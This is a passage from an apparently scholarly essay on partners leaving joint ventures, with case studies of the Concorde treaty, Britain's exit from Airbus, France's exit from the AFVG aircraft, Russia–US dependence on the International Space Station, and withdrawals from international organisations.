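British ministers deliberately left a break clause out of the Concorde agreement. *Concorde* (Owen, 2002) contains Cabinet papers and the recollections of ministers, officials and engineers at a 1998 seminar. Aubrey Jones, the minister who first suggested the project to France in 1959, had hoped that the Treasury would find it hard to cancel something shared with another country. Peter Thorneycroft, who did most of the negotiating, told an official that nobody could begin such a large venture with the French on the assumption that it would stop. Eileen Denza, a Foreign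 Office lawyer, recalled that colleagues who questioned the missing clause were told it was deliberate, because the French usually backed out.

The missing clause made the treaty a credible commitment in Williamson's sense. But it also had no stage at which the governments could reconsider, however much the costs rose. The table shows how the estimates grew. The 1964 figure comes from Touscoz and the others from Owen.

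| Date | Cost to both countries | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| November 1962 | £150–170 million | Development |
| May 1964 | Nearly twice the first estimate | Development |
| July 1967 | £550–600 million | Development |
| Final | About £1,100 million | Development |
| Final | Over £1,700 million | All public spending, including about £880 million from Britain |

Inflation and the devaluation of the pound explain part of the increase, and repeated redesigns explain much of the rest. In 1962 the Cabinet had heard that the two countries might sell substantially fewer than 170 aircraft. They built 16 for airline service and in effect gave 14 of them to British Airways and Air France.

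### The attempt to cancel

On 26 October 1964 the new government published a statement on the economy, in which it promised to cut "prestige projects" and announced that it had asked France to re-examine Concorde urgently. Roy Jenkins, the aviation minister, had learned of this only the day before the Cabinet approved it. He thought the aircraft was a poor investment, but argued that Britain should not confront the French with a decision it had made alone. He lost the argument and had to fly to Paris to explain. His most senior official called the government's methods "a text book example of how not to do it". Ministers then played the decision down, and by mid-November they were telling Parliament that they had decided only to ask for a review (Hansard, 1964).

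Jenkins hoped the French would respond with their own proposals. They refused to negotiate, so Britain had to either break the treaty or carry it out. Touscoz considered this a skilful reply, since Britain had no legal argument for changing the terms.

France's position was weak. The prime minister, Georges Pompidou, said publicly that if Britain left, France would look for other partners. But the US *Telegram From the Embassy in France to the Department of State* reported that the choice seemed to be between "abdication" and going on alone, and that one French official thought it too late to cooperate with the Americans. Touscoz doubted that France could have finished the aircraft by itself. If Britain had broken the agreement, SNECMA would have gained the rights to the Olympus engine but probably could not have used them.

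France could still threaten to sue. Jenkins correctly told Parliament that the agreement did not provide for indemnities if it ended (Hansard, 1964), but a court can award damages that a treaty does not mention. The government's law officers advised that France would win at the International Court of Justice. Denza, who researched the precedents, found that Britain would have to compensate France for losses caused by the withdrawal. In her summary, Britain would have paid for half of an aircraft that brought credit only to France.

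Jenkins remembered the likely damages as £200 million, which is probably too high for 1964. If the first estimate of the development cost had not quite doubled by then, Britain's half of the total would have been less than £170 million. Denza said that the damages figure rose with the cost of the aircraft, and the Cabinet minutes record £200 million in January 1968.

The government also faced pressure at home. French and British aircraft unions met in Paris and London, and in December they jointly called for the project to continue unchanged. Touscoz thought their influence was important and perhaps decisive. In early January 1965, the British were willing to build prototypes but not yet to promise production. On 20 January, Jenkins told Parliament that the government still had doubts but would stand by the treaty.

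Jenkins later received hints from senior people, which he could not verify, that France would have accepted the end of the project without going to court if Britain had persisted after the third French note. Handel Davies, a British official close to his French counterparts, thought that France would have sued. Jenkins answered that the French finance minister would not have wanted to. If Jenkins was right, Britain gave in to a bluff of the kind that Schneider and Cederman modelled, except that France threatened to sue rather than to leave.

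He also believed that a private approach in October could have led both governments to drop the aircraft quietly. The French already had serious worries about it, but Britain's public announcement gave them a reason to defend it. Each government might have been glad to end the project by agreement, but the first to say so risked being blamed and sued. In 1966 the Cabinet secretary, Burke Trend, wondered whether the French would really mind stopping if they could blame Britain entirely.

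### How the threat of damages changed the sums

In January 1968 ministers had estimates of the financial effect of leaving Concorde at once. Britain would save about £200 million, but would have to pay £50 million to its own firms for cancelled work and perhaps £200 million in damages to France. It would lose £50 million if it had to pay the damages and gain £150 million if it did not. On these figures, leaving was worthwhile only if the chance of having to pay damages was below 75%. Trend had asked six months earlier whether France would really go to court, but the attorney-general, the government's chief legal adviser, advised against taking the risk.

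Rising costs did not make the choice easier. Suppose two partners share a project's remaining cost of 100 equally. If a partner that leaves must still pay its share, it saves 50 by leaving but owes 50. If the remaining cost doubles to 200, it saves 100 and owes 100. The overrun makes the partner want to leave more, but it still gains nothing by leaving. In practice, it also loses its share of any sales and of the technology.

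Britain had one possible way out. The attorney-general advised that if it became clear by 1969 that the aircraft could not succeed commercially, Britain could probably leave without paying damages. Waiting would cost another £100 million, and the payments to British firms would still be £50 million. This was £100 million less than leaving at once and paying France. Tony Benn, the technology minister, agreed terms with his French counterpart that in effect defined what would count as a fundamental change of circumstances. Concorde first flew in March 1969. According to FlightGlobal's *How Concorde's flight impeded UK axe*, the flight influenced the attorney-general's advice two weeks later on the chances of cancelling. After the flight, it was presumably harder to argue that technical problems had ruined the aircraft.

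### Sunk costs and relations with Europe

By June 1966 Britain had spent only about £40 million on Concorde, out of an expected £250 million. Sunk cost therefore explains little about the decision of January 1965. It may explain more about later decisions. If an aircraft will be worth 30 and cost 100, nobody should start it, but once the partners have spent 80, they gain by spending the last 20. Each delay in cancelling Concorde reduced what Britain could save.

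In early 1974, officials of both countries concluded that the aircraft was not commercially viable and that its market had virtually disappeared. That gave the governments the fundamental change they had been looking for. In July, Wilson, back in office, and the new French president, Valéry Giscard d'Estaing, nevertheless took about fifteen minutes to agree to complete 16 aircraft and no more. Ken Binning, who ran the British side of the programme, recalled that they appealed to honour. They also had jobs and voters to consider. A French engineer estimated that more than 90 per cent of French people opposed cancellation. Benn, now the industry secretary, had political ties to Bristol, where thousands of people worked on the aircraft. At a mass meeting there, someone passed him a note reminding him that his job depended on the workers. Cancelling in 1974 would have put honour, jobs and votes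 at risk, which was a different reason to continue from the money already spent.

Diplomacy over Europe mattered most at the beginning. The Conservative government of 1962 wanted to join the European Economic Community, and Thorneycroft saw a joint airliner as part of Britain's move towards Europe. De Gaulle still vetoed Britain's entry two months after the treaty. Jenkins, who described himself as the most pro-European member of Wilson's first government, did not think Europe influenced the Cabinet much in 1964, although he himself worried about relations.

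Britain applied again to join the Community in 1967. Trend observed that July that continuing with Concorde had certainly not reduced French opposition. But after de Gaulle's second veto, British embassies reported that most of the five members other than France would probably see withdrawal from Concorde as pique. Leaving might therefore have damaged relations with countries that supported Britain's application.

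Legal damages seem to best explain the decisions of 1965 and 1968, because without them the government's own figures favoured leaving. Johnman and Lynch (2002), in *A Treaty too Far?*, likewise describe how ministers discovered that the agreement had the full force of a treaty, so that cancelling might cost more than continuing. They conclude that both governments had put technology and politics ahead of economics when they signed it. Damages explain less about 1974, when France might have agreed to stop, and jobs and prestige probably mattered more by then.

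### Britain leaves Airbus

Trend had concluded from Concorde in 1966 that future agreements of this kind should set a cost ceiling and let the partners reconsider if costs rose too far. The Airbus agreement of September 1967, a memorandum of understanding between Britain, France and West Germany, came closer to this. It set July 1968 as the date for the next phase. The partners planned a short-haul airliner with about 300 seats. *Perfidious Albion?*, a study of the British withdrawal, explains that France would lead the design in exchange for a British engine, the Rolls-Royce RB207. The British manufacturer Hawker Siddeley would help to design the airframe.

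Rolls-Royce soon had a better customer in the American manufacturer Lockheed, which wanted a different engine, the RB211, for its three-engined TriStar. Roger Béteille, who led the technical work on Airbus, heard that Rolls-Royce's engineers were spending more of their time on the RB211 and arranged a meeting at the firm's base in Derby. He learned there that the two engines for an Airbus would cost more than the three for a TriStar, although the Airbus would carry fewer passengers. Rolls-Royce was still in the project but was already putting less effort into it, which Clark and colleagues would count as a form of exit.

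The other partners responded by designing a smaller aircraft, with about 250 seats, that could use engines already under development for American airliners. This protected them against delays at Rolls-Royce. It also removed much of Britain's reason for taking part, because supplying the engine had been the main benefit to Britain. A substitute for what one member supplies can therefore reduce that member's interest in staying as well as its leverage.

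Benn called the Airbus worthy of support in April 1968. By August he had doubts about its commercial prospects, and in December he refused to commit the government to financing any new proposals from the consortium. The partners had changed the design and had not started the next phase on the original terms, so Britain could withdraw without breaking a promise like the one in the Concorde treaty. It did so in early 1969.

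The cost of Concorde probably made Britain's withdrawal from Airbus more likely. Philip Jones, an official on the Concorde programme, recalled that ministers had considered cancelling it and investing in Airbus instead. He thought the decision to build a supersonic aircraft had made Airbus a low priority. John McEnery, who had worked on aircraft projects at the British embassy in Bonn, disagreed. He pointed out that Britain had explored a subsonic airbus very actively, but had divided its money between engines and aircraft. *Perfidious Albion?* counts the commitment to Concorde among the reasons for the withdrawal. A government that cannot leave one expensive project may have to save money by leaving another, even if the other has better prospects.

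### The wing maker that stayed

France and West Germany could replace the British government more easily than they could replace Hawker Siddeley. The government had mainly offered money and an engine. West Germany agreed to pay as much as France, rather than the smaller share it had accepted in 1967, and the American company General Electric supplied engines for the first aircraft. But Hawker Siddeley had already done much of the work on the wing and had designed airliner wings before. West Germany had little recent experience of designing them because its aircraft industry had declined after the war. Sud Aviation had designed airliners, but it would have needed time to develop a new wing, and the partners were trying to catch up with American competitors.

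Suppose the aircraft would be worth 100 with Hawker Siddeley's wing and 70 with a later one from another firm, and Hawker Siddeley could earn 10 from other work. An agreement then adds 100 − 70 − 10 = 20. If the two sides split that equally, Hawker Siddeley receives the 10 it could have earned elsewhere plus 10 from the agreement, or 20 in total. The British government had no such leverage from its funding, because German money could buy the same tools and pay the same engineers.

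Hawker Siddeley therefore stayed as a subcontractor. It put its own money into the wing, and the West German government financed much of the rest. McEnery recalled in Owen that the Bonn embassy had helped bring the firm into Airbus without any British money being spent, and he credited this with Britain's place in Airbus thirty years later. Keeping the firm made Britain's exit less damaging to the other partners, who lost a government's contribution but did not have to design a new wing.

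After the British government left the project, the firm that made the wing could use it to bargain over its own contract, but Britain had no vote on the choice of engine or the next model. Had the government stayed, it could have used the wing to support its demands on other questions.

Britain's return to Airbus began in the late 1970s, when the consortium was planning a smaller model, the A310. British Aerospace, which had absorbed Hawker Siddeley in 1977, had the experience to design the wing. Boeing also wanted the firm to make wings for its new 757, which gave British Aerospace a valuable outside option. *Perfidious Albion?* dates Britain's decision to rejoin to August 1978. British Aerospace became a full partner on 1 January 1979 with 20 per cent of the consortium. The French and West German partners kept 37.9 per cent each, and a Spanish firm held the remaining 4.2 per cent.

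To rejoin, Britain had to pay towards development that the others had already financed, as well as a share of the new model's costs. Leaving had saved it money while the first Airbus was hard to sell. But the 1967 plan would have given Britain 37.5 per cent, the same as France, and it returned with about half that. Its partners had taken the early risks and now needed Britain only for the wing.

### France leaves with an aircraft of its own in reserve

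France left a joint project with Britain, the Anglo-French Variable Geometry aircraft (AFVG), two years before Britain left Airbus. The two governments had agreed in May 1965 to develop a light combat aircraft, the Jaguar, and the more advanced AFVG, whose wings would sweep back for high speed and forward for extra lift. Britain came to depend on the AFVG, the historian Samuel Hollins writes in History Today. The Labour government had cancelled three British military aircraft and ordered only 50 American F-111s, and in 1966 it called the AFVG the core of its long-term aircraft programme.

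The British assumed that BAC would lead the design, because a French firm was leading work on the Jaguar's airframe. The French manufacturer Marcel Dassault was unlikely to accept this. In May 1967 the French asked for better performance, which would have raised the projected costs by 20 per cent. Britain cautiously agreed, provided that France confirmed BAC's leadership. In June the French government wanted to cut £150 million from military spending for 1968–70. Its defence minister, Pierre Messmer, warned that the cuts would probably end the project. Wilson planned to ask de Gaulle to delay a decision, but France withdrew on 19 June before he could.

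That September Messmer disclosed that Dassault was developing its own variable-geometry aircraft, the Mirage G. He privately assured the British that France would pay only for prototypes. Even so, the Mirage G meant that France could leave the AFVG without giving up the technology. Britain's alternatives were poor. A national aircraft would have been very expensive, and defence officials thought a junior role for BAC in a version of the Mirage G would be humiliating.

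In Clark and colleagues' game, France could have won concessions, but a partner with a very good alternative may leave without asking for any. Britain might have kept France in by offering Dassault the leadership, the one concession it was unwilling to make. Even that might not have been enough, since the French government did need to save money. British officials suspected that Dassault was the main reason France left, but the evidence is inconclusive.

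Unlike the Concorde treaty, the agreement on the Anglo-French Variable Geometry (AFVG) aircraft did not stop a partner from leaving early in the project. Britain went on to develop the Tornado combat aircraft with West Germany and Italy, and never again built a new combat aircraft with France.

### Governments or manufacturers?

Treating France as a single partner with a good outside option does not explain why it had that option and Britain did not. In *Who's in the cockpit?*, DeVore and Weiss (2014) attribute the difference to how each country organised its economy. They draw on varieties of capitalism, a theory of how relations between governments and firms differ among rich countries. In France, the heads of large defence firms and senior officials belonged to the same close networks, so a firm like Dassault could in effect veto a joint project it disliked. British firms had weaker ties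 to the government, so ministers could impose a joint project on them even when the firms were lobbying for a promising British design.

On this account, France left the AFVG more because Dassault did not want it than because of the budget cuts. Britain kept looking for partners because its government wanted joint projects and its manufacturers could not stop the government from pursuing them. The theory also suggests that whether a country has an outside option depends partly on political choices. Britain's firms had been capable of designing advanced combat aircraft, but the government had cancelled their projects.

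Dassault had commercial reasons for wanting independence. Between 1960 and 1995 it exported 1,717 of the 2,841 combat aircraft it built, or about 60 per cent. Foreign customers bought only 26 per cent of the three types that Britain developed with partners. A French government might reasonably have supported Dassault on these grounds even if the firm had lacked special influence over officials.

DeVore and Weiss studied combat aircraft, and their explanation fits the two airliners less well. Britain's withdrawal from Airbus fits in one respect, since the government left a project in which Hawker Siddeley wanted to remain. But the government's choice also suited Rolls-Royce, which had a better customer in Lockheed. The British government set out to cancel Concorde but stayed in the project, as the manufacturers and unions wanted. The treaty explains this better than the structure of the economy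 does.

The domestic account and the theory of outside options can both be right about the AFVG. Dassault's influence helps to explain why France kept the ability to build combat aircraft alone, and this ability made leaving easy. In 1985 France left again, this time from the talks that led to the Eurofighter. The other countries had this time agreed, in West Germany's case reluctantly, to make Dassault the lead firm, but France still preferred to build its own aircraft.

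## The International Space Station: partners who each control a part the others need

France could leave joint combat aircraft projects because it could build such aircraft alone, but no partner in the International Space Station has been able to run the station alone. From 2011 to 2020 the United States could not even send astronauts there without buying seats from Russia. It now has its own transport again, and what it paid before and after is on record.

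### What each side supplies

Roscosmos, the Russian space agency, operates one of the station's two connected segments, and NASA operates the other with its Canadian, European and Japanese partners. Mission controls in Moscow and Houston each command their own segment. Thin air at the station's altitude slows it, so it gradually sinks unless an engine pushes it back up. SpacePolicyOnline's *NASA IG Worries About Lack of Redundancy for ISS Operations* explains that Russia provides this propulsion. Large American solar arrays generate most of the electricity, including some that the Russian segment uses. American gyroscopes hold the station's orientation, but Russian thrusters have to take over when the gyroscopes reach their limits.

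| Period | Who carried crews | Who kept the station at altitude |
|---|---|---|
| 2000–2011 | The American Shuttle and the Russian Soyuz; mostly Soyuz alone for three years after the Shuttle Columbia broke up in 2003 | Russian engines, with help from visiting Shuttles |
| 2011–2020 | Soyuz alone | Russian engines, with help from European cargo craft until 2015 |
| Since 2020 | Soyuz and Crew Dragon, built by the American company SpaceX | Russian engines, with some boosts from American cargo craft since 2022 |

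Neither side could detach its segment and carry on. The American segment would lose altitude and eventually fall to Earth uncontrolled. The Russian segment would be short of electricity, partly because the solar panels on its oldest module, Zarya, were folded in 2007 to make room for American radiators. Spacewalkers have also joined the two segments with power and data cables. The United States paid for Zarya and owns it, although Russia built it and it is part of the Russian segment.

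Under Hart and Moore's theory, assets that work only together should have a single owner, but this was not possible for sovereign states. Each partner instead kept the residual control rights over modules the others needed. This made the modules mutual hostages in Williamson's sense, but NASA did not rely entirely on that arrangement. When Russia's money troubles delayed Zvezda, the module with the main engines, by about two years in the late 1990s, NASA paid the US Naval Research Laboratory to build a temporary replacement. Zvezda reached orbit in 2000, and the replacement never flew.

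### A right to leave at a year's notice

The partner governments signed the Intergovernmental Agreement on the station in January 1998. According to the Dutch government's treaty database, Verdragenbank, it took effect between the United States and Russia only in March 2001. By then, the first modules had been in orbit for more than two years.

The Concorde treaty did not mention withdrawal, but this agreement allows it at any time. JAXA's *Article 28 Withdrawal*, from the Japanese space agency, gives the terms:

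- A partner must give at least one year's written notice to the United States government, which keeps the treaty.
- All the partners must try to agree the terms of the withdrawal before it takes effect, so that the programme can continue.
- If Canada leaves, it must hand over whatever the United States needs to keep using the Canadian equipment, including drawings, software and spare parts. The United States must pay adequate compensation for any equipment that Canada transfers.
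- A partner that leaves keeps its rights and obligations on liability and on the exchange of data and goods.

The article's stated reason for the rule on Canada, which supplied the station's robotic arm, is that its contribution is "an essential part" of the station. Russia's engines were at least as essential, but Russia has no similar duty. It would presumably have refused one, since it had run its own space stations for decades. If Russia left, the others would have a year to negotiate and no right to keep its engines. Leaving is unattractive because the departing partner would have nowhere else to send its crews. It would not owe damages simply for leaving, whereas Britain might have owed them if it had left the Concorde project.

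### The price of a Soyuz seat

The Shuttle made its last flight in July 2011. The NASA Office of Inspector General's *NASA's Management of Crew Transportation to the International Space Station* (2019) lists 70 Soyuz seats that NASA had bought for flights from 2006 to 2020, for a total of $3.9 billion. A round trip averaged $55.4 million, but the most expensive seat cost four times as much as the cheapest. The 12 seats that NASA used or ordered for flights after 2017 averaged $79.7 million, compared with about $50 million for the earlier 58.

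| Seat | Price |
|---|---|
| Cheapest Soyuz seat | $21.3 million |
| Average of the 70 Soyuz seats | $55.4 million |
| Five Soyuz seats that Boeing resold, from 2017 | $74.7 million |
| Two Soyuz seats bought in March 2018 | $86 million |
| Crew Dragon, estimated in 2019 | $55 million |
| Boeing's Starliner, estimated in 2019 | $90 million |

The estimates for the two American spacecraft also come from the Inspector General, as reported in GeekWire's *NASA watchdog report sharpens SpaceX vs Boeing spaceship cost debate*.

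Business Insider's *Russia is squeezing NASA for more than $3.3 billion* attributed the increase to a monopolist taking full advantage of its position. Inflation accounts for little of the rise. American consumer prices went up by about a quarter between 2006 and 2018, which would have raised the price of a seat from $21.3 million to about $27 million. Russian prices reached roughly two and a half times their 2006 level, but the rouble fell from about 27 to the dollar to about 63, so Russian prices rose by about a tenth in dollars. Inflation explains more of the increase before the rouble collapsed in 2014. But NASA agreed to pay more than $80 million a seat for 2018 in August 2015, when the rouble had already lost about half its value.

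Higher costs probably explain some of the rise. In the mid-2000s Russia had to send up Soyuz craft for its own crews anyway and could sell a spare seat cheaply, as it did to tourists for around $20 million. After the Shuttle retired, NASA and its partners needed about six seats a year, and Russia had to build additional spacecraft to provide them. The early price may therefore have been well below the average cost of a seat. Reliable figures for what a Soyuz flight cost Russia are hard to find, but three seats bring in $64 million at $21.3 million each and $258 million at $86 million each. A spacecraft that Russia had flown since the 1960s seems unlikely to have become that much more expensive to build and launch.

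Boeing's resale also suggests that the price depended more on NASA's lack of alternatives than on costs. The Russian manufacturer of the Soyuz had given Boeing the right to sell the five seats as settlement for a failed joint venture to launch rockets from a platform at sea. Boeing asked somewhat less than Roscosmos was charging for similar seats, but it had no reason to ask much less, since it had few seats to sell and NASA had no other seller to turn to.

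Bargaining power therefore seems to be the main reason for the rise. Not all of it was hold-up, though, because NASA had chosen to depend on Soyuz for a few years. It originally expected American companies to start flying crews in 2015. The start was first delayed to 2017, which NASA's Office of Inspector General attributes to Congress granting less money than NASA requested from 2011 to 2013. Technical problems at SpaceX and Boeing caused most of the delay after that. The purchases for flights after 2017 look more like hold-up, because NASA had planned to have its own transport by then.

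### Why Russia did not charge more

Russia could probably have charged more than it did, because even $86 million a seat was small compared with what NASA stood to lose without the seats. NASA was spending $3 billion to $4 billion a year on the station, and much of that would have been wasted without astronauts to use the station. The Inspector General calculated that if the American segment's crew fell from four to one, research time over six months would fall from 1,786 hours to 143.

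Russia also kept selling Soyuz seats to NASA when relations were bad. In April 2014, after the United States imposed sanctions over the annexation of Crimea, Russian deputy prime minister Dmitry Rogozin suggested that Americans use a trampoline to reach the station. NASA astronauts continued to fly on schedule, because Roscosmos needed the money and its cosmonauts needed American electricity.

A much higher price would also have strengthened the case in Congress for financing American spacecraft. Spaceflight Now reported in 2014 that the Inspector General thought seats on these spacecraft might cost more than Soyuz seats. Later Soyuz prices stayed a little below the estimate for Starliner, roughly where a seller would set them if it wanted to avoid giving its customer another reason to leave.

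However, the price did not fall as the American spacecraft neared completion. A substitute lowers the price once the buyer can credibly use it, and NASA could not do so until 2020. NASA also had to order seats long before it knew whether the American spacecraft would be ready, because a Soyuz took three years to build. As the end of its monopoly approached, Roscosmos had less future business to lose by charging a high price. In Klein's terms, this narrowed the relationship's self-enforcing range.

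### What changed when Americans could fly themselves

SpaceX flew its first crew to the station in May 2020. NASA bought its last Soyuz seat from Roscosmos for a flight that October. The most it ever paid for a seat was about $90 million, according to the NASA Office of Inspector General. In July 2022 NASA and Roscosmos agreed to exchange seats without payment, with an American flying on Soyuz for each Russian on SpaceX's Crew Dragon.

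While Russia was the only carrier, NASA paid it hundreds of millions of dollars a year for access. NASA now has something equivalent to offer, and the two sides trade one seat for another. Russia lost that income, but both sides had a practical reason for the exchange. If one spacecraft has to stop flying, the other can still bring up at least one person trained to run each segment.

By August 2019 NASA had awarded $8.5 billion to develop the American spacecraft and fly 12 missions, which would carry at least 48 astronauts. The same number of Soyuz seats at $86 million each would have cost $4.1 billion, so NASA was paying about $4.4 billion extra for its independence, more than it had paid for all 70 Soyuz seats. NASA should recover part of this on later flights if they are cheaper than Soyuz would have been, and the new spacecraft also made room for a larger crew. Being able to reach the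 station whatever Russia decided was a better reason for the programme than the expected savings on seats, which would not have justified it alone. This reason became stronger after Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022.

American suppliers could raise their prices too. In 2016 NASA feared an 18-month gap in flights and agreed to pay Boeing $287.2 million more than its fixed-price contract specified for four missions. Some officials believed that Boeing would otherwise leave the programme. The Inspector General judged $187 million of the increase unnecessary, partly because NASA was about to buy Soyuz seats that would help fill the gap. The Inspector General also noted that NASA had not asked SpaceX for an offer. NASA could have sued Boeing for breaking the contract, but Boeing still won better terms when NASA was worried about losing it.

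### Russia's announcement that it would leave

After the invasion, Rogozin, who by then ran Roscosmos, demanded that Western governments lift sanctions on Russian space companies as a condition of normal cooperation. They refused. On 26 July 2022 his successor, Yuri Borisov, told President Putin that Russia had decided to leave the station "after 2024".

At that point the partners had agreed to operate the station until 2024, so the statement did not commit Russia to breaking a promise or to leaving on a particular date. Russia never followed the statement with the written notice that Article 28 requires, and in 2023 it agreed to stay until 2028.

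The threat was weak by the test of Clark and colleagues. The other partners needed Russia's engines, but Russia had no credible exit, because it had no other station and leaving would have halted its crewed spaceflight for years. Russia also could not easily bluff about having an alternative, because a new station takes years to build and other governments would notice the construction.

The announcement does not appear to have won Russia anything from its partners. The sanctions remained, and the two agencies had already agreed to exchange seats earlier that July. The announcement may have helped Roscosmos argue at home for a national station. Russia also kept some freedom by putting off a commitment. Interfax's *NASA, Roscosmos yet to approve deorbit plan for ISS* reported that NASA had expected Russia's approval of its plan for ending the station by the summer of 2023, but still had no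 agreement in June 2024.

That plan creates further dependence, because the station weighs over 400 tonnes and has to come down over an empty part of the ocean. NASA had intended to use Russian cargo craft for the final descent. In June 2024 it hired SpaceX to build a special vehicle instead, although the size of the task might have required one even if relations with Russia had been perfect. According to the NASA Office of Inspector General's *NASA's Management of Risks to Sustaining ISS Operations through 2030* (2024), the plan still relied partly on Russian propulsion, and it was unclear whether a controlled descent would be possible without a Russian commitment.

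### A damaged launch pad and a leaking tunnel

A Soyuz launch in November 2025 damaged Site 31 at the Baikonur cosmodrome in Kazakhstan, the only pad from which Russia could then launch crews. Crew Dragon kept flying, and it took the cosmonaut Andrei Fedyaev to the station under the seat exchange, which this time protected Russia against a failure of its own transport. If Soyuz had still been the only way to get crews to the station, every partner would have had to wait for the repairs.

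The next Soyuz crew, which included the American Anil Menon, left from Site 31 on 14 July 2026. ABC News' *NASA chief visits Russia's space launchpad for U.S.-Russian crew launch* (2026) describes the flight as the start of an eight-month stay. The previous crew had gone up less than eight months earlier, so the damage seems to have had little effect on crew rotation, but it showed how much Russia's own access to the station depended on one pad.

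A leak has caused more friction between the agencies. Air has been escaping for years through cracks in a small tunnel that leads to a docking port on Zvezda. SpaceNews reported that, according to the 2024 audit, NASA and Roscosmos had not agreed on what leak rate would be too high. In June 2026 the leak worsened, and NASA ordered its astronauts to prepare for evacuation while it disagreed with Russia about how to repair the cracks, according to the South China Morning Post's *Astronauts take shelter as air leaks worsen on International Space Station* (2026).

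*Astronauts on International Space Station take shelter in SpaceX Dragon* (Wall, 2026) describes how five people sheltered in the Crew Dragon while cosmonauts worked on the leak. One of them, the American Chris Williams, had arrived on a Soyuz. Russia has the right to decide how to repair its own module, even though a mistake could endanger everyone on board. NASA could not overrule Russia, but with its own spacecraft at the station, it could act on its own view of the risk. Before 2020, NASA astronauts' only lifeboat was a Soyuz.

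Six weeks later, the two countries agreed to keep the station going through 2030. The Moscow Times' *Russia and U.S. Agree to Extend ISS Operations Through 2030* (2026) notes that as recently as August 2025 the head of Roscosmos, Dmitry Bakanov, had spoken of an agreement to run it only until 2028. In October Bakanov announced that the exchange of seats would also continue until 2030, at the Americans' request, according to Говорит Москва's *В «Роскосмосе» сообщили о продлении перекрёстных полётов на МКС до 2030 года*. NASA confirmed the extension in November, and its spokesman said the flights keep people on board who can do essential maintenance and spacewalks, according to Говорит Москва's *NASA подтвердило продление соглашения с «Роскосмосом» о перекрёстных полётах на МКС*.

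The partners may stay together even longer. NASA and Congress want to keep the station until at least 2032, according to Turner's *NASA astronauts briefly shelter in 'safe haven' procedure following worsening leaks* (2026). Russia's first deputy prime minister, Denis Manturov, confirmed in October that Russia was discussing an extension to that date with its partners, according to Sputnik's *俄副总理：俄正在与伙伴国讨论国际空间站延期运行至2032年的问题* (2026).

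### Substitutes and the dependence they create

Mutual dependence has restrained the American and Russian governments. They have kept the station running through the annexation of Crimea, the war in Ukraine and several rounds of sanctions, while most of their other cooperation in space collapsed. Plans for Russia to join NASA's lunar programme, Artemis, failed, and Russia turned to China for lunar exploration instead. The two governments shared no spacecraft on the Moon that either would lose by leaving.

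But each side has had good reason to reduce its dependence. NASA replaced Soyuz first because American companies could build a crew capsule, whereas replacing Russia's engines would have meant adding a large new propulsion system to a station already in orbit. Cargo craft have provided only part of what those engines do. Russia plans to begin deploying its own station in 2028, and Bakanov has presented it as a way to work with other countries regardless of the policies of "unfriendly" states.

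NASA spent billions of dollars to stop needing Soyuz, but the substitute, Crew Dragon, has left it dependent on SpaceX. Boeing's Starliner was supposed to provide a second American route, but it was still uncertified years after Crew Dragon was certified. Soyuz is now NASA's backup if it loses Dragon. In 2024 NASA's Office of Inspector General warned that NASA relied on a single launch provider for crew and cargo and would need its international partners again if that provider's rocket stopped flying. In June 2025, during a quarrel with President Trump, SpaceX's chief executive, Elon Musk, announced that the company would start taking Dragon out of service, but he withdrew the threat within hours.

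Neither side yet has a replacement for the whole station. NASA intends to rent space on commercial stations, and its Inspector General thought the agency might have to keep the ISS running longer if they were late. Russia's own station is also still only a plan. Once either side has somewhere else to send its crews, a threat to leave will be more believable than it was in 2022, though the other side may by then have less reason to make concessions to prevent it.

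## How often states leave international organizations, and what their threats win

Historians study Concorde and the atomic partnership because they were dramatic, so these cases are a poor guide to how often partners leave or what an ordinary threat achieves. The broadest evidence comes from international organisations. For *Exit from International Organizations* (2025), the political scientists Inken von Borzyskowski and Felicity Vabulas searched news archives for departures since 1914, because organisations do not report them to any common register. Their data cover 198 states and 534 organisations that each have a treaty, at least three member states, a secretariat and regular meetings.

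### Few departures, many threats

States rarely leave international organisations. *Why do Countries Walk Away from International Organizations?* (2026), a policy brief, counts 488 exits. About a fifth were suspensions by other members, and the rest were withdrawals. States withdrew 387 times between 1914 and 2022, or three to four times a year worldwide. The rate has not risen, although there are now many more organisations to leave. Departures cluster in times of upheaval, as when the Axis powers left the League of Nations. About half of the states that withdrew later came back. The United States has left UNESCO, the UN's cultural organisation, twice and returned twice, and it is due to leave again at the end of 2026.

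The data stop before the second Trump administration, which announced in January 2026 that the United States would leave 66 international bodies, the longest such list any state had published. But only a few of the 66 are formal organisations of the kind in the data, and the United States belongs to about 90 organisations of that kind. It is staying in the UN, where it has a veto in the Security Council, and in the World Bank, where it has the most votes.

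States threaten to leave far more often than they leave. The brief puts the share of threats that states do not carry out at about 90 per cent, while Vabulas put it at 80 per cent in an interview with Khan (2025), *Dr. Felicity Vabulas on her book “Exit from International Organizations”*. A threat that was not carried out may have succeeded, failed or lost its purpose. In 2018 the United States announced that it would leave the Universal Postal Union, obtained lower costs, and cancelled its withdrawal before the waiting period ended. Several African governments threatened to leave the International Criminal Court, and most reversed course after a change of government, a legal obstacle at home or new talks with the court. Vabulas pointed out that Kenya stayed but remained hostile.

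The brief gives no success rate for threats, which would be hard to calculate because an organisation may change for reasons unrelated to the threat. After President Trump threatened to leave NATO in 2018, for example, other members sped up their military spending, but they had already agreed to the target in 2014. The brief suggests that threats from strong states are more likely to win real changes, and that a departure alone rarely brings deep reform. *Between Crisis and Revival*, a study of regional organisations, finds that changes that follow threats and departures often strengthen the organisation.

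### Who leaves, and what it costs them

Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas see most withdrawals as a last attempt to bargain after voice has failed. States are more likely to leave when their preferences have moved away from those of other members, as measured mainly by votes at the UN. Declining powers are also more likely to leave. Their threats will carry less weight in future, so they have a reason to use them now, whereas a rising power can wait. Britain was in a similar position in 1942, when its atomic research was "a dwindling asset". Nationalist and populist governments have not been consistently more likely to withdraw. The most frequent leavers include the United States, Canada and Britain.

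Bargaining does not explain every departure. Burundi left the International Criminal Court in 2017 after the court began examining human rights abuses there. Its government probably wanted to escape the court more than to reform it, and the other members could hardly have offered it immunity.

States that leave tend to suffer afterwards. Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas found that political risk firms are more likely to downgrade them, that other countries are less likely to sign treaties with them, and that states that leave win fewer temporary seats on the UN Security Council. Some of this may reflect earlier quarrels, since a state that has fallen out with its partners is likely to lose votes and treaties whether it leaves or not. The remaining members also lose the departing state's contributions. The World Health Organization received 20 per cent of its budget for 2022 and 2023 from the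 United States, according to IDDRI's *The United States' withdrawal from international organizations* (2026).

### Whether the organisation survives

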